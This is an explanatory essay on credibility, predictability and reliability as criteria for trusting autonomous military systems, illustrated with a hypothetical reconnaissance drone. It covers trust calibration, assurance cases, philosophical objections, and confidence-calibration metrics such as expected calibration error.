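# Credibility, Predictability and Reliability as Trust Criteria for Autonomous Systems, and Their Use in Regulation

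## Autonomous systems, trust and the military setting

An autonomous system is a machine that selects its own actions towards a goal, without direct human control of each step. Examples include self-driving cars, some drones and some weapons. People who use such a machine depend on choices they did not make and often cannot observe, so they need a reason to expect those choices to be good. Three criteria for this trust often appear in discussions of autonomous systems. Credibility is whether a system's outputs, and the claims people make about it, deserve belief. Predictability is how well people can foresee its behaviour, and reliability is how likely it is to do its job. All three matter to governments that want to regulate military systems.

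An operator might mark an area of countryside on a map and launch a reconnaissance drone to search it for armoured vehicles. The drone plans its own route, and when its software classifies something in the camera's view as an armoured vehicle, it sends a picture, a position and a label to an analyst, who decides what to do. If the army removes the analyst to save minutes, the same report goes straight to a missile launcher, which fires on the reported position. The drone and its software are the same, but the launcher now fires on anything the software mislabels as an armoured vehicle.

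### Automation and autonomy

Writers usually distinguish automated from autonomous machines by how far a person could predict their behaviour. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) sets out the common labels. "Automatic" devices, such as toasters and trip wires, respond in a simple, mechanical way. "Automated" ones, such as programmable thermostats, follow more complex rules. Some writers reserve "autonomous" for machines that direct themselves or learn, so that nobody can predict their behaviour directly from the code. A drone that photographs every square of a fixed grid is automated in this sense, while one that turns back by itself for a second look at a suspicious hedge is nearer to autonomous. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) cites a definition by Andrew Williams under which an autonomous aircraft's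 overall activity will be predictable, although its individual actions may not be. For example, an operator would know that the drone will search an area, but not which hedge it will look behind.

Nobody has found a firm line between these labels. Scharre and Horowitz list self-driving cars as automated, though people commonly call them autonomous, and Boulanin and Verbruggen report that experts dispute the boundaries both within and between their fields. Besides a machine's complexity, people may also mean its relation to a human controller. A system with a human "in the loop" stops and waits for input. With a human "on the loop", it runs by itself while somebody watches and can step in. With the human "out of the loop", nobody can step in. Even a very simple machine, such as a landmine, can operate with the human out of the loop.

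Scharre and Horowitz argue that we learn little from a machine's complexity or the human control over it until we know which function it performs. A mine and a toaster both run on a simple switch and need no human once they are set going, but they differ in what the switch sets off. Boulanin and Verbruggen take the same approach in their survey of military systems. In *Trusted autonomous systems in defence*, a review of British policy, Krause (2021) concludes that autonomy in defence is a matter of degree and prefers to speak of "systems with autonomous capabilities". The drone shows why this wording is more useful. It navigates and identifies vehicles by itself, though a person checks the identification in the first version, and it does not choose the search area in either version. Only the decision to attack passes from a person to the drone in the second version.

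That change brings the drone under some definitions of an autonomous weapon system, meaning a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The drone carries no explosive, but Scharre and Horowitz count the sensor, the launcher, the targeting process and the communications links as parts of one weapon system, even when they sit on separate platforms. So the drone and the launcher together would qualify under the similar definition that the United States adopted in 2012. The British definition of 2017 is stricter and requires a system "capable of understanding a higher-level of intent and direction", which the drone probably is not. Two allied armies with identical equipment could therefore disagree about whether they have an autonomous weapon.

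### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust involves a trustor, the party that depends, and a trustee, the party or thing it depends on. The terms come from research on organisations, where Mayer and Davis define trust as the trustor's willingness to be vulnerable to the trustee's actions. Vulnerability is exposure to harm if the trustee fails or misbehaves, so trust arises only where something can go wrong. The willingness must also come from an expectation that the trustee will behave well. Faith, unlike trust, goes without evidence or beyond what the evidence supports. Assurance is the structured evidence and argument that would justify confidence.

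Reliance is the act of depending, whatever the attitude behind it. *Trust in automation*, a research review by Lee and See, defines trust as an attitude from which an intention may follow, which places it slightly earlier in the chain than Mayer and Davis do. Lee and See also separate trust from behaviour, because other factors, such as workload and people's confidence in their own skill, affect behaviour too. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on. An analyst who acts on every report from the drone may think highly of it or may simply have forty other reports to read, and a count of accepted reports would not show which. This is a problem for research, since some experimenters measure trust by whether people take a machine's advice.

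Trustworthiness is whatever makes trust in a system warranted. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (Tate, 2021) divides it into three parts: the system dependably does what it should when used correctly, it dependably does nothing undesirable when used correctly, and the people who work with it will dependably use it correctly. Tate illustrates the third part with a self-driving car that leaves its driver idle for hours and then sometimes needs sudden, decisive action. He argues that such a car cannot be trustworthy, however good its software, because people are very bad at watching without taking part.

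Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's actual trustworthiness; over-trust exceeds that level and under-trust falls short of it. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* over-trusted its automated navigation system and did not intervene when it malfunctioned, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. As an example of under-trust, Lee and See give the operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. The same person can go from one error to the other. In *Trusted Partners*, a study of military human-machine teams, Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) report that users tend to begin with high expectations and, once the machine makes a mistake, lower their trust in it more than the mistake warrants.

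Because autonomy varies by function, trust should too, which Lee and See call functional specificity. A sensible analyst might trust a drone completely to fly its route, fairly well to find vehicles on an open road, and hardly at all to tell a burnt-out tank from a working one. Calibrating trust this way requires knowing what the system can do in each case, and that knowledge is often missing for new military machines.

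### Why armed forces face the problem sharply

Military systems, unlike most civilian ones, face an enemy who is trying to make them fail. An enemy who learns that drones are looking for armour will hide the armour, put out decoys or look for a way into the software. Computer vision is vulnerable to deception because it finds mathematical patterns in images and so goes wrong in ways that a human observer would not. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe an experiment in which researchers altered a picture of a lion so slightly that no human eye could see the change, and the software relabelled it a library. The experiment is more than ten years old, and an enemy in the field works with paint and netting rather than pixels, but a human looking at the scene may still have no idea that anything is wrong. Target recognition also has trouble without enemy interference. In 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen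 wrote that its performance fell off rapidly in cluttered surroundings and bad weather. In *Trust or Bust*, a review of 45 articles on autonomous weapons, Cools and Maathuis (2024) report that object recognition has improved greatly since then but is still weak in complex environments.

Armies also have little time to react to some attacks. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that can fire by themselves, under human supervision, when an attack comes too fast for a person to respond. On 2 April 2003 in central Iraq, one such system, an American Patriot missile defence battery, misclassified a US Navy F/A-18 returning from Baghdad as an incoming ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", and because the system was in automatic mode, it fired within seconds and killed the pilot. Investigators partly blamed "unwarranted and uncritical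 trust in automation". But according to Konaev and colleagues, the crews had also had too little practice in telling friendly aircraft from missiles and were expecting a chemical attack, so the attitude of a few operators does not explain the whole episode.

It is uncertain how much the obvious remedy, keeping a person in the sequence like the analyst who checks the drone's reports, would help. An analyst who agrees with the drone every time adds delay and very little protection. Konaev and colleagues describe a simulator experiment in which 25 pilots received an automated warning of an engine fire while every other engine reading was normal. All 25 shut the engine down. They also missed 55 per cent of the other automation failures that the experimenters had planted, such as a wrongly loaded altitude, and more experienced pilots were less likely to notice them. The group was small and the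 equipment was rule-based. Konaev and colleagues say it is hard to predict whether learning software, whose reasoning users cannot follow, will make people more credulous or more wary.

Realistic tests might settle how much trust the drone deserves, but they are scarce. A test range can provide tanks and even fog, but it cannot easily provide an opponent who has studied the drone for a month and is trying hard to survive. Testing is harder still when software keeps learning, since a result describes only the version tested. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) cites the *Summer Study on Autonomy*, a study for the US Department of Defense, which judged conventional testing "inadequate for testing software that learns and adapts". Civilian systems can also perform much worse in use than in tests. Uber's self-driving software recognised pedestrians accurately in simulation,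 but investigators of the crash in which one of its cars killed a woman in Arizona in 2018 found that it did poorly with people who crossed where they should not or walked beside a bicycle. Tate compares the situation to the early days of civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it would bear.

The people most exposed to the drone's errors may have had no say in its use. Soldiers who act on its reports accept a risk, if only by serving in an army that uses it, but a family in the farmhouse beside the parked vehicle has not. In Mayer and Davis's terms, the family are vulnerable without being trustors, and well-calibrated trust on the army's side protects them only as far as its interests match theirs. A commander might reasonably tolerate one false report in ten if a false report means a wasted missile, but the family, who could be killed by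 one, would have reason to reject that rate.

International humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, exists partly for such people. Three of its rules, all in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty of 1977, bear directly on the drone:

- **Distinction:** those who fight must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives.
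- **Proportionality:** an attack is unlawful if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
- **Precaution:** those who plan or carry out an attack must take constant care to spare civilians, which includes doing everything feasible to verify the target and calling the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.

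The same treaty obliges its parties to review the legality of new weapons before they use them. A correct label from the drone helps with distinction but doesn't settle it, since an armoured vehicle may be an ambulance or its crew may be surrendering. The label contributes almost nothing to judging proportionality, which must take into account the farmhouse and the value of that particular vehicle on that day. Cools and Maathuis report that no practical method yet exists for reproducing such an assessment in software. In the first version of the drone, the analyst and the commander can assess what the label leaves out. In the second, whoever switches the system on must settle these matters in advance for every vehicle it might find.

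How much anyone can settle in advance depends on the three criteria. Credibility concerns whether the analyst should believe the words "armoured vehicle" when they appear on the screen. It applies to the maker's promises as well as the machine's reports. Schmitz (2025) studied an autonomous maritime system intended for places such as the waters under Arctic ice, and found that operators wanted credible people behind the system as well as good technical performance.

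Predictability is how well people can anticipate, before launch, what a drone will do over a particular valley, in particular weather and against a particular enemy, and what will follow from its actions. A drone that labelled every school bus an armoured vehicle would be quite predictable in that respect, but its reports of armour would not be credible. Reliability is the probability, across many flights, that a drone will perform its function under stated conditions for a stated time.

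## Faith, trust and assurance

Suppose an army has just bought the reconnaissance drone. An operator who has read only the maker's brochure launches it for the first time and sends a patrol when it reports an armoured vehicle. She is acting on faith, because a brochure is poor evidence for a decision that could get the patrol killed. Six months later she has flown the drone forty times over similar farmland and compared most of its reports with what the patrols found, so if she sends a patrol now, she is acting on trust. Her replacement has never flown the drone, but he can depend on assurance, because he knows that a safety authority has examined the test results and approved the drone for this task in this kind of terrain.

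The patrol goes out each time, but the reasons an operator could give afterwards differ. She may also have one kind of reason without another. For example, if she saw the drone label a combine harvester as a tank yesterday, she may not trust it today, even though the authority's approval still stands.

### Trust

Rousseau, Sitkin and colleagues (1998), in *Not So Different After All*, looked for common ground in how psychologists, economists and sociologists use the word "trust". They defined trust as a psychological state in which someone intends to accept vulnerability because they have positive expectations of another's intentions or behaviour. *What does “trust” mean in relation to AI systems?*, a discussion card for people who develop AI for the British armed forces, still starts from this definition.

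Like Mayer and Davis, Rousseau and colleagues define trust as requiring both vulnerability and a positive expectation. Their definition covers expectations about intentions *or* behaviour, so a person could trust something that has no intentions.

In their 2004 review, Lee and See also describe three bases for trust. Performance is what the automation does, including its past record. Process is how it works, and whether that method suits the situation. Purpose is why the designers built it, and whether people are now using it for that. The operator knows about performance if she knows that 36 of the drone's 40 reports were correct. She knows something about process if she has learnt that the software depends heavily on outlines, because she can then expect trouble with vehicles under netting. She knows about purpose if she knows that the designers meant the drone to tell an analyst where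 to look, and its good record is then a weak reason to connect it to a missile launcher.

Lee and See expect trust to be more robust when it has more than one of these bases. This seems right for the drone. An operator who knows only its record cannot interpret the first bad mistake and may stop using the drone. An operator who also understands the process can attribute the mistake to netting and keep trusting the drone over open fields.

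Assaad's *Trustworthy Autonomy and AI in Safety-Critical Domains*, a policy brief on a 2024 workshop with Australian defence officials, companies and academics, uses a shorter definition from a paper she co-wrote in 2023. It defines trust as "confidence in the reliability of a system" when people use it as intended. Konaev and colleagues similarly define trust as confidence in the reliability of a system's conclusions and in its ability to accomplish defined tasks. Such definitions are useful to engineers because they can measure reliability, and Assaad's has the further advantage of tying trust to an intended use.

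Assaad's account keeps trust distinct from reliability, since an operator can be confident in an unreliable drone or doubt a reliable one. She describes over-trust as too much confidence in a system, which would make no sense if trust and reliability were the same. But she limits the operator's confidence to the drone's reliability, and she leaves out vulnerability. A technician who runs the drone on a workshop bench may be quite confident that it is reliable, but she loses nothing if it is not, so Rousseau and colleagues would not call that trust. A drone might also find vehicles very reliably while a flaw in its radio lets the enemy read every report. An operator who suspected the flaw could have full confidence in the drone's ability to find vehicles and would still be foolish to trust it.

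A defender of the definition could reply that keeping reports secret is part of the drone's job, so the leaking drone is unreliable after all. That works, but if reliability has to include everything anybody wants from the drone, it is no longer a probability that a test team can estimate, and the definition loses its main advantage. In a separate article, *What does it mean for AI to be 'trustworthy'?*, Assaad speaks of technology that people can use "safely and reliably", and "safely" covers some of the harms that a success rate alone would miss. RUSI, a British defence research institute, goes further and holds that trust in AI depends on more than performance and reliability. Assaad's definition is probably best read as describing the part of trust that testing can support.

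### Faith

*Trust in Close Relationships* (Rempel, Holmes and Zanna, 1985), an influential study of couples, divides trust in a partner into predictability, dependability and faith, which is the most developed stage. Predictability comes from seeing a partner behave consistently. Dependability is a judgement about the partner as a person, based mostly on occasions when the partner could have let the other down and did not. Faith is the conviction that the partner will go on caring in circumstances neither has yet met.

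*Trust between Humans and Machines, and the Design of Decision Aids* (Muir, 1987) applied this scheme to machines. After ten flights, the drone's operator can predict that it will turn back for a second look at a suspicious hedge, so it is predictable to her. After it has brought back usable pictures through fog and radio jamming, she stops thinking about single flights and regards it as dependable. When the unit moves to the mountains, where nobody has flown the drone, she expects it to do well there too. This expectation is faith in Muir's sense, and it grew out of a good deal of evidence.

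In both Muir's usage and the stricter one, faith is dependence beyond what the evidence supports. The two usages differ in whether they count it as an achievement. Between partners it may well be one, because a person who knows that someone has faith in them can try to deserve it, which may help make the belief true. But the operator's faith has no effect on how the drone's software copes with snow, so she needs test flights in the mountains. Until she has them, it is sensible to treat the drone there much as she would treat a new one.

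Experiments suggest that faith in machines often comes early. In *Trust in Automation, Part II*, Muir and Moray (1996) had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with a pump they could control by hand or leave on automatic. Lee and See point out that the operators seemed to go through the stages of trust in reverse, with faith mattering most at the start and predictability later. This may be because people usually read or hear about a machine before they see it work. Muir and Moray also found that operators' trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed, and that any sign of incompetence lowered it, even when the plant's output didn't suffer.

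In the same experiments, the more the operators trusted the automation, the less they monitored it, which is a more worrying result for the drone. An operator who has checked forty reports and found them good will check fewer of the next forty. After a software update or a change of season, her trust may rest on evidence that no longer applies to the drone. Trust can turn into faith in this way without the operator feeling any different.

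People can also come to rely on a report more than the evidence justifies as it passes from one person to another. Thorne's *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust too much* recounts a CNN investigation of an incident in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. A US special operations analyst asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about a Chinese ship, and the chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when an official looked more closely and found the mistake. The account depends on CNN's sources, but if it is accurate, the people preparing the raid may have had no faith in chatbots, since they received an ordinary report in an ordinary format. The drone's reports could mislead in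 the same way if a headquarters copied them on to its map without marking them as unchecked.

### Assurance and the assurance case

Assurance puts the justification for trust in writing, so that people other than the operator can examine it. Tate calls a system assured when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to authorise its use in specified contexts. One therefore has to ask whose confidence is at issue, how much the risks require, and how much the evidence justifies. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a short guide from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, warns that assurance is not a guarantee. An assured drone may still fail, and people should be able to judge from its assurance roughly how likely that is.

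The evidence is usually organised in an assurance case, which links a claim about a system to its evidence by explicit argument. Engineers often call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. For the drone, a team would begin with a claim specific enough that evidence could count against it. "The drone is trustworthy" is too vague. The team might instead claim that over open farmland, in daylight and without snow, at least nine in ten of the drone's reports of armoured vehicles are correct, and that this is good enough for an analyst who looks at each picture before anyone acts. Each part of that claim limits what the team has to show and what the army may then do with the drone.

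The argument comes next. It breaks the claim into smaller ones and explains why they add up to it. The team might argue that the software labels pictures correctly in the laboratory, that the camera and the onboard computer work equally well in the air, that analysts catch most of the remaining errors, and that nobody has changed the software since the tests. This step is often the weakest for autonomous systems. Dstl explains that engineers of traditional systems can break a clear requirement down into precise small ones and test each. "Find armoured vehicles" is harder to break down. It leaves open whether a burnt-out tank or an armoured ambulance counts. In practice, the people who labelled the training pictures decide, because the software learns from their labels what to treat as an armoured vehicle.

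Each of the smaller claims needs supporting evidence. Some evidence concerns how the drone was built. For example, the team could show that several people labelled the same pictures separately and that somebody looked into the disagreements. Other evidence comes from the finished product, such as a trial in which 285 of 300 reports were correct. Seemingly minor details can undermine either kind of evidence. Dstl compares testing the software on its training pictures to giving a student the exam paper with the answers. The drone's computer may also store numbers less precisely than the larger machine used to train the software, so a laboratory score may not hold in flight.

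Somebody should then attempt a rebuttal of the case, which may attack the evidence, the argument or the claim itself. Dstl advises assessors to look for evidence against the system, and suggests that anyone who finds none has probably not looked hard enough. A critic of the drone's case might object that every trial flight took place in June, that the trial involved no decoys, or that the analysts knew they were being assessed. Tate gives an example of this last problem. Software for interpreting medical images helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments, but in clinics it raised costs without improving detection. Some researchers attribute this to people behaving differently when they know they are in an experiment.

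Suppose the team accepts the point about decoys, puts out twenty of them, and the drone reports nine as armoured vehicles. The claim now fails wherever the enemy uses enough decoys. The team could retrain the software, but the old results would then be of little use, since Dstl advises testing again after every change to the data, the algorithm or the hardware. It could instead limit the claim to areas where nobody has seen decoys. The claim would then stand, but it might be useless against a competent enemy.

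Finally, an authority decides whether the surviving case is strong enough for the proposed use, and it should take the scale of that use into account. If one report in ten is false, a unit with five drones that each send four reports a day will receive about two false reports daily, while an army with five hundred such drones will receive about two hundred. The approval does not carry over to the version of the drone that reports straight to a missile launcher, because the argument relied partly on analysts catching most errors, and the rest of the case does not support the claim without them.

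A safety case can also look complete and be worthless. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft that had a safety case, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that the people responsible for the case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for some thirty years, and so had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. The document presented their faith in the aircraft as assurance. This is why the rebuttal step matters so much, and why it is useful to have people on the team who would be pleased to see the case fail.

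### Whether trust can be "built in"

Tate thinks it is wrong to say, as companies and governments often do, that developers should build trust into autonomous systems. A tailor can build durability into a coat because durability is a property of the coat, but trust is a state of the people who deal with a system. It depends on their training, what they have seen the system do, and events unrelated to the system, and it changes over time. Tate concludes that every important kind of trust takes deliberate work beyond design and testing.

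Part of that work is to find out what different people need. According to Tate, a commander who will send the drone out needs assurance. The operator needs to rely on it appropriately, which depends on a good interface and practice as well as test results. Legislators have to justify the money, and the public wants to believe that the drone serves national security within acceptable ethical limits. Evidence that satisfies one audience may mean nothing to another. When American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service, it publicised that the captain's wife and the first officer's mother were on the first flight, which might reasonably give a nervous passenger some comfort but would be no use to a regulator.

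Tate applies the same reasoning to transparency. The explanation people need depends on their role, which complicates many writers' assumption that people will trust a system appropriately once they can see how it works. A box drawn round the part of a picture that produced the label can help an operator, but it would not help an authority that needs error rates across a thousand pictures. Guidance from the University of York seems to reflect a similar concern, since it lists communication as an element of safety assurance, alongside confidence and trust.

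Some of this dispute is about words. When engineers speak of building in trust, many of them mean building a trustworthy system, and Tate says this of one of the papers he criticises. He also accepts that design matters a great deal. Designers have to decide early how people and machine will share the work, and he thinks later changes to training or the interface cannot generally repair a bad decision. His claim is therefore that good design is necessary for appropriate trust but does not produce it alone. This is weaker than "trust cannot be built in", but it still affects anyone who buys drones. On Tate's view, the army must budget for trials with its own analysts as well as for the drones, and keep paying for trials after delivery.

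### The objection that machines cannot be trusted

Some philosophers would reject most of this vocabulary because they think people can rely on machines but cannot trust them. Baier (1986), in *Trust and Antitrust*, distinguished trust from mere reliance with the example of Kant's neighbours, who supposedly used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept late one day, she argued, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, since he had never agreed to be their clock. Trust involves depending on another's goodwill and, unlike this sort of reliance, can be betrayed. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, applies this kind of reasoning to AI and concludes that nobody can trust it, because it has no emotions and nobody can hold it responsible for what it does. By this standard, the drone's operator can rely on it, as Kant's neighbours relied on him, but cannot trust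 it. If the drone mistakes a tractor for a tank, it has malfunctioned, and it makes no sense to resent it.

One reply is that "trust" can have a narrower meaning. RUSI says that people trust AI when they hold certain expectations of its behaviour, without attributing intentions or morality to it. Rousseau and colleagues leave room for this view by accepting expectations about behaviour alone as a basis for trust. This reasonably answers the objection to the word, but not Baier's point that such trust lacks something present in trust between people.

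Another reply is that people who seem to trust a machine really trust its designers and the officers who approved it, and those people are capable of betrayal. The operators in Schmitz's maritime study, who wanted credible people behind the system, would probably agree. But this cannot fully explain trust in machines. An analyst may trust the designers completely and still doubt the drone's reports in fog, and it is hard to describe her doubt without mentioning the drone.

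Nguyen (2022), in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, answers the objection more directly by arguing that to trust something is to rely on it without questioning whether it is reliable. A climber trusts a rope in this sense, because she could not climb well if she kept wondering whether it would hold, and she may feel something like betrayal if it breaks. An analyst who has stopped opening the drone's pictures trusts the drone in the same way. Such trust is dangerous in a military setting, because the army employs the analyst to question whether the drone is reliable.

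If goodwill is part of the meaning of trust, Baier and Ryan are right and the drone does not qualify as something people can trust. But the operators in Muir and Moray's plant rated their trust in the automation, and their ratings correlated closely with how much they used it, so psychologists have an attitude to study whether or not philosophers call it trust. For regulation, the most important part of the objection is about responsibility. If people speak of trusting the drone as they would a colleague, they may come to blame it for its mistakes instead of the people who could have prevented them. Assaad partly accepts the objection. She describes trust as a human concept, says that machines lack the capacity to trust, and concludes that measures to encourage confidence in a system must work at the human level. Roff and Danks, by contrast, hold that operators of weapons that adapt to their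 surroundings need something close to interpersonal trust.

### Credibility, predictability and reliability as a set

None of the authors above proposes credibility, predictability and reliability together as tests for a system, and no established scheme seems to use exactly these three. Of the three, Assaad's definition includes only reliability. The three ideas come from separate literatures. Credibility comes mainly from research on persuasion. *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) showed that people changed their opinions more after reading an article if they thought it came from a respectable source. Predictability was already a component of trust for Rempel and colleagues, and it later became a term in diplomatic debates about autonomous weapons. Reliability comes from engineering, where people estimate it by counting failures.

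Because the words have different origins, experts use them differently. The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA, 2026) reports that panels of experts listed trust, reliability and predictability among the terms that mean different things in different communities. Technical specialists narrow a term until they can measure it, while lawyers and diplomats may leave it open so that it can cover unforeseen cases. A diplomat who asks for a reliable drone and an engineer who promises one may therefore mean different things by "reliable".

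The three criteria belong together because each helps with a different decision: whether to act on a report, whether to launch, and how many drones to buy. A good result on one does not make up for a bad result on another. Mayer and Davis made this point about people, using the example of a supervisor who always punishes whoever brings bad news. He is predictable, but nobody will trust him with bad news. They therefore left predictability out of their scheme, which divides trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity.

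Other schemes group these ideas differently. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), a literature review, identifies eight qualities, including reliability, robustness and security but not credibility or predictability. Ming Hou, a Canadian defence scientist, has a seven-part model of trust between people and military machines. In The American Bazaar's summary of it, reliability, consistency and predictability are all part of performance.

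| Scheme | Its parts | Credibility | Predictability | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rempel and colleagues | Predictability, dependability, faith | No direct counterpart | A part of its own | Close to dependability |
| Mayer and Davis | Ability, benevolence, integrity | Partly under integrity | Left out on purpose | Partly under ability |
| Lee and See | Performance, process, purpose | No direct counterpart | Under performance | Under performance |
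| *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* | Eight qualities, including robustness, security and usability | Absent | Absent | A part of its own |
| Hou | Seven parts, including performance, communication and transparency | Closest to communication and transparency | Under performance | Under performance |

Credibility has the weakest support in these schemes. The older ones describe a partner, an employee or a controller on a factory floor, whose actions matter more than their messages. A reconnaissance drone produces little except messages, so whether to believe them becomes a separate question. Predictability and reliability overlap, and Lee and See, among others, put them under one heading. They do differ in some cases. A drone that fails at random on one flight in five has a known reliability of 80 per cent, but nobody can predict whether its next flight will succeed.

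The table also shows that the three criteria leave out motives, which Rempel and colleagues, Mayer and Davis, and Lee and See all include under faith, benevolence or purpose. A list of criteria for machines might understandably drop them because a drone has no motives, but its makers and owners do. Credibility covers their motives only where they affect what somebody claims about the drone. The drone with the leaking radio could send believable reports, fly exactly as its operator expects and hardly ever break down. If its maker had put the leak there on purpose, the drone would still meet all three criteria, but the army should not fly it.

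## What credibility means and how it is tested

Credibility can concern a system's messages or its maker's claims about the system, and the two call for different evidence. An analyst who receives the message "armoured vehicle, 90 per cent" from a reconnaissance drone can check it against the picture, or compare past messages with what patrols found. Her commander, who had to decide months earlier whether to believe the maker's promise that nine in ten of the drone's reports would be correct, needed to know who ran the maker's tests, how they ran them, and whether anyone without a stake in the sale had repeated them. A credible maker does not guarantee credible messages, since an honest maker may sell a poor drone and publish its error rate.

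### From persuasive people to persuasive computers

Research on credibility began with human sources. In the 1951 experiment by Hovland and Weiss, Yale students read short articles on four topics, one of them whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine. Everyone read the same texts, but the name at the end varied, so some students thought the submarine article came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and others thought it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Over all four topics, opinion moved towards the article's position in a net 23.0 per cent of cases when the source was respectable and in 6.6 per cent when it was not. Students did about equally well on a quiz about the facts whichever kind of source was named, so the name mainly affected whether they accepted the conclusion. The comparison rests on only 61 students.

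Hovland and his colleagues divided credibility into expertise and trustworthiness, meaning roughly whether the source is in a position to know and whether it honestly passes on what it knows. In *Credibility and Computing Technology*, Tseng and Fogg (1999) apply both parts to computers. They define credibility as believability and insist that it is a perception held by the person judging, not a property of the machine. They also distinguish four types by source. Presumed credibility comes from general assumptions, such as the idea that computers do not make mistakes. Surface credibility comes from appearance, reputed credibility from third-party reports, and experienced credibility from a person's own use.

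A regulator needs a different notion of credibility, because an authority cannot approve a drone on the ground that analysts find it believable. Approval depends on whether reports and claims deserve belief. Tseng and Fogg's terms are still useful for describing mistaken perceptions. People make a "gullibility error" when they believe a computer that is not credible, and an "incredulity error" when they reject one that is. These errors closely resemble over-trust and under-trust. According to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, a pilot in one American trial switched off an AI assistant before it could support the flight, which was an incredulity error if the assistant would have helped.

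A drone's expertise can be measured by how often its labels are right. Honesty has no equally obvious counterpart because the software has no motives, but people also expect an honest witness not to sound surer than she is, and engineers can test whether a drone reports more confidence than its accuracy justifies.

### Confidence calibration

Many systems report on themselves as well as on the world. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, gives the example of an unmanned vehicle that tells its operator how likely its plan is to succeed. The drone does something similar when it attaches a confidence score to each label. The score is calibrated if it matches how often the label is right, so that about 80 of every 100 reports with a score of 0.8 are correct. Calibrated trust is the same idea applied to a person's attitude. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017),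 in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid \hat{P}=p)=p \quad \text{for all } p \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } 1$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the software's label, $Y$ is the true one and $\hat{P}$ is the confidence score.

Nobody can check this for every possible score with a finite number of reports. Testers therefore sort the reports into bins, for example all those with scores between 0.8 and 0.9, and compare the average score in each bin with the share of correct reports. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of reports in each bin:

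$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $M$ is the number of bins, $|B_m|$ is the number of reports in bin $m$, $n$ is the total number of reports, acc is the share of reports in the bin that were correct, and conf is their average score.

Suppose the drone sends 200 alerts in a season, each with 90 per cent confidence, and patrols find that 120 were correct. Its accuracy is 60 per cent, 30 points below its confidence, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.30. An analyst who relied on the confidence score would have expected 20 false alerts, but there were 80.

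Suppose the drone also sent 300 alerts at 70 per cent confidence, of which 210 were correct. That bin has no gap, so the ECE falls to (200/500) × 0.30 + (300/500) × 0 = 0.12, but the alerts the analyst is most likely to act on are no better calibrated than before. For risky applications, Guo and colleagues also give a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is still 0.30 here. A buyer who sees only the ECE could miss the problem.

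Guo and colleagues found that larger networks tended to be overconfident. On a standard set of small pictures, a 5-layer network of an older design had an average confidence close to its accuracy, while a modern 110-layer network was more accurate but had an average confidence well above its accuracy. Training may explain this, because a network's score improves as it puts a higher probability on the right label. Once the network labels nearly all its training pictures correctly, it can improve its score further only by becoming more confident. Guo and colleagues did not claim to have proved the cause, and larger networks are not always overconfident. *VOLTA* (2026) cites a comparison in which newer designs combined high accuracy with good calibration.

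Engineers can often correct the scores without changing the rest of the software. Guo and colleagues recommend temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a single number. Engineers choose the number using labelled pictures that the network has not trained on, so that its scores match how often it is right. The drone's 90 per cent would become something like 60 per cent. It would still give the same labels and be wrong four times in ten, but the analyst could now tell this from the score.

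Recalibration works only if the pictures used for it resemble those the drone will meet. According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detection software, calibration often breaks when conditions change and is hard to restore without labelled pictures from the new conditions. Defense One described a severe case in 2021, in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental US Air Force program performed well when it looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. Testers then gave it data from a different sensor that looked for several missiles from almost straight above. It was right about 25 per cent of the time but 90 per cent confident. These are one general's rounded figures, but one would expect such a gap when a detector meets an unfamiliar angle. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) offers a partial remedy, which adjusts confidence scores according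 to how familiar the scene is to the software. It improved calibration in changed conditions.

Drones make it harder to judge which detections are correct. Testers usually accept a detection if the box that the software draws overlaps enough with the true box around the object. They divide the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, and often require a result of at least 0.5. If a vehicle fills a square 40 pixels wide and the drone's box is two pixels too far to the left, the result is about 0.90. If the vehicle is so distant that it fills a square 4 pixels wide, the same two-pixel shift gives 0.33, and the tester records an error although the drone found the vehicle. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) identifies this problem in infrared pictures of people taken from drones and proposes a measure that depends less on the size of the target. An ECE therefore means little until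 the tester explains which detections counted as correct, and a patrol commander may want a looser rule than a missile crew.

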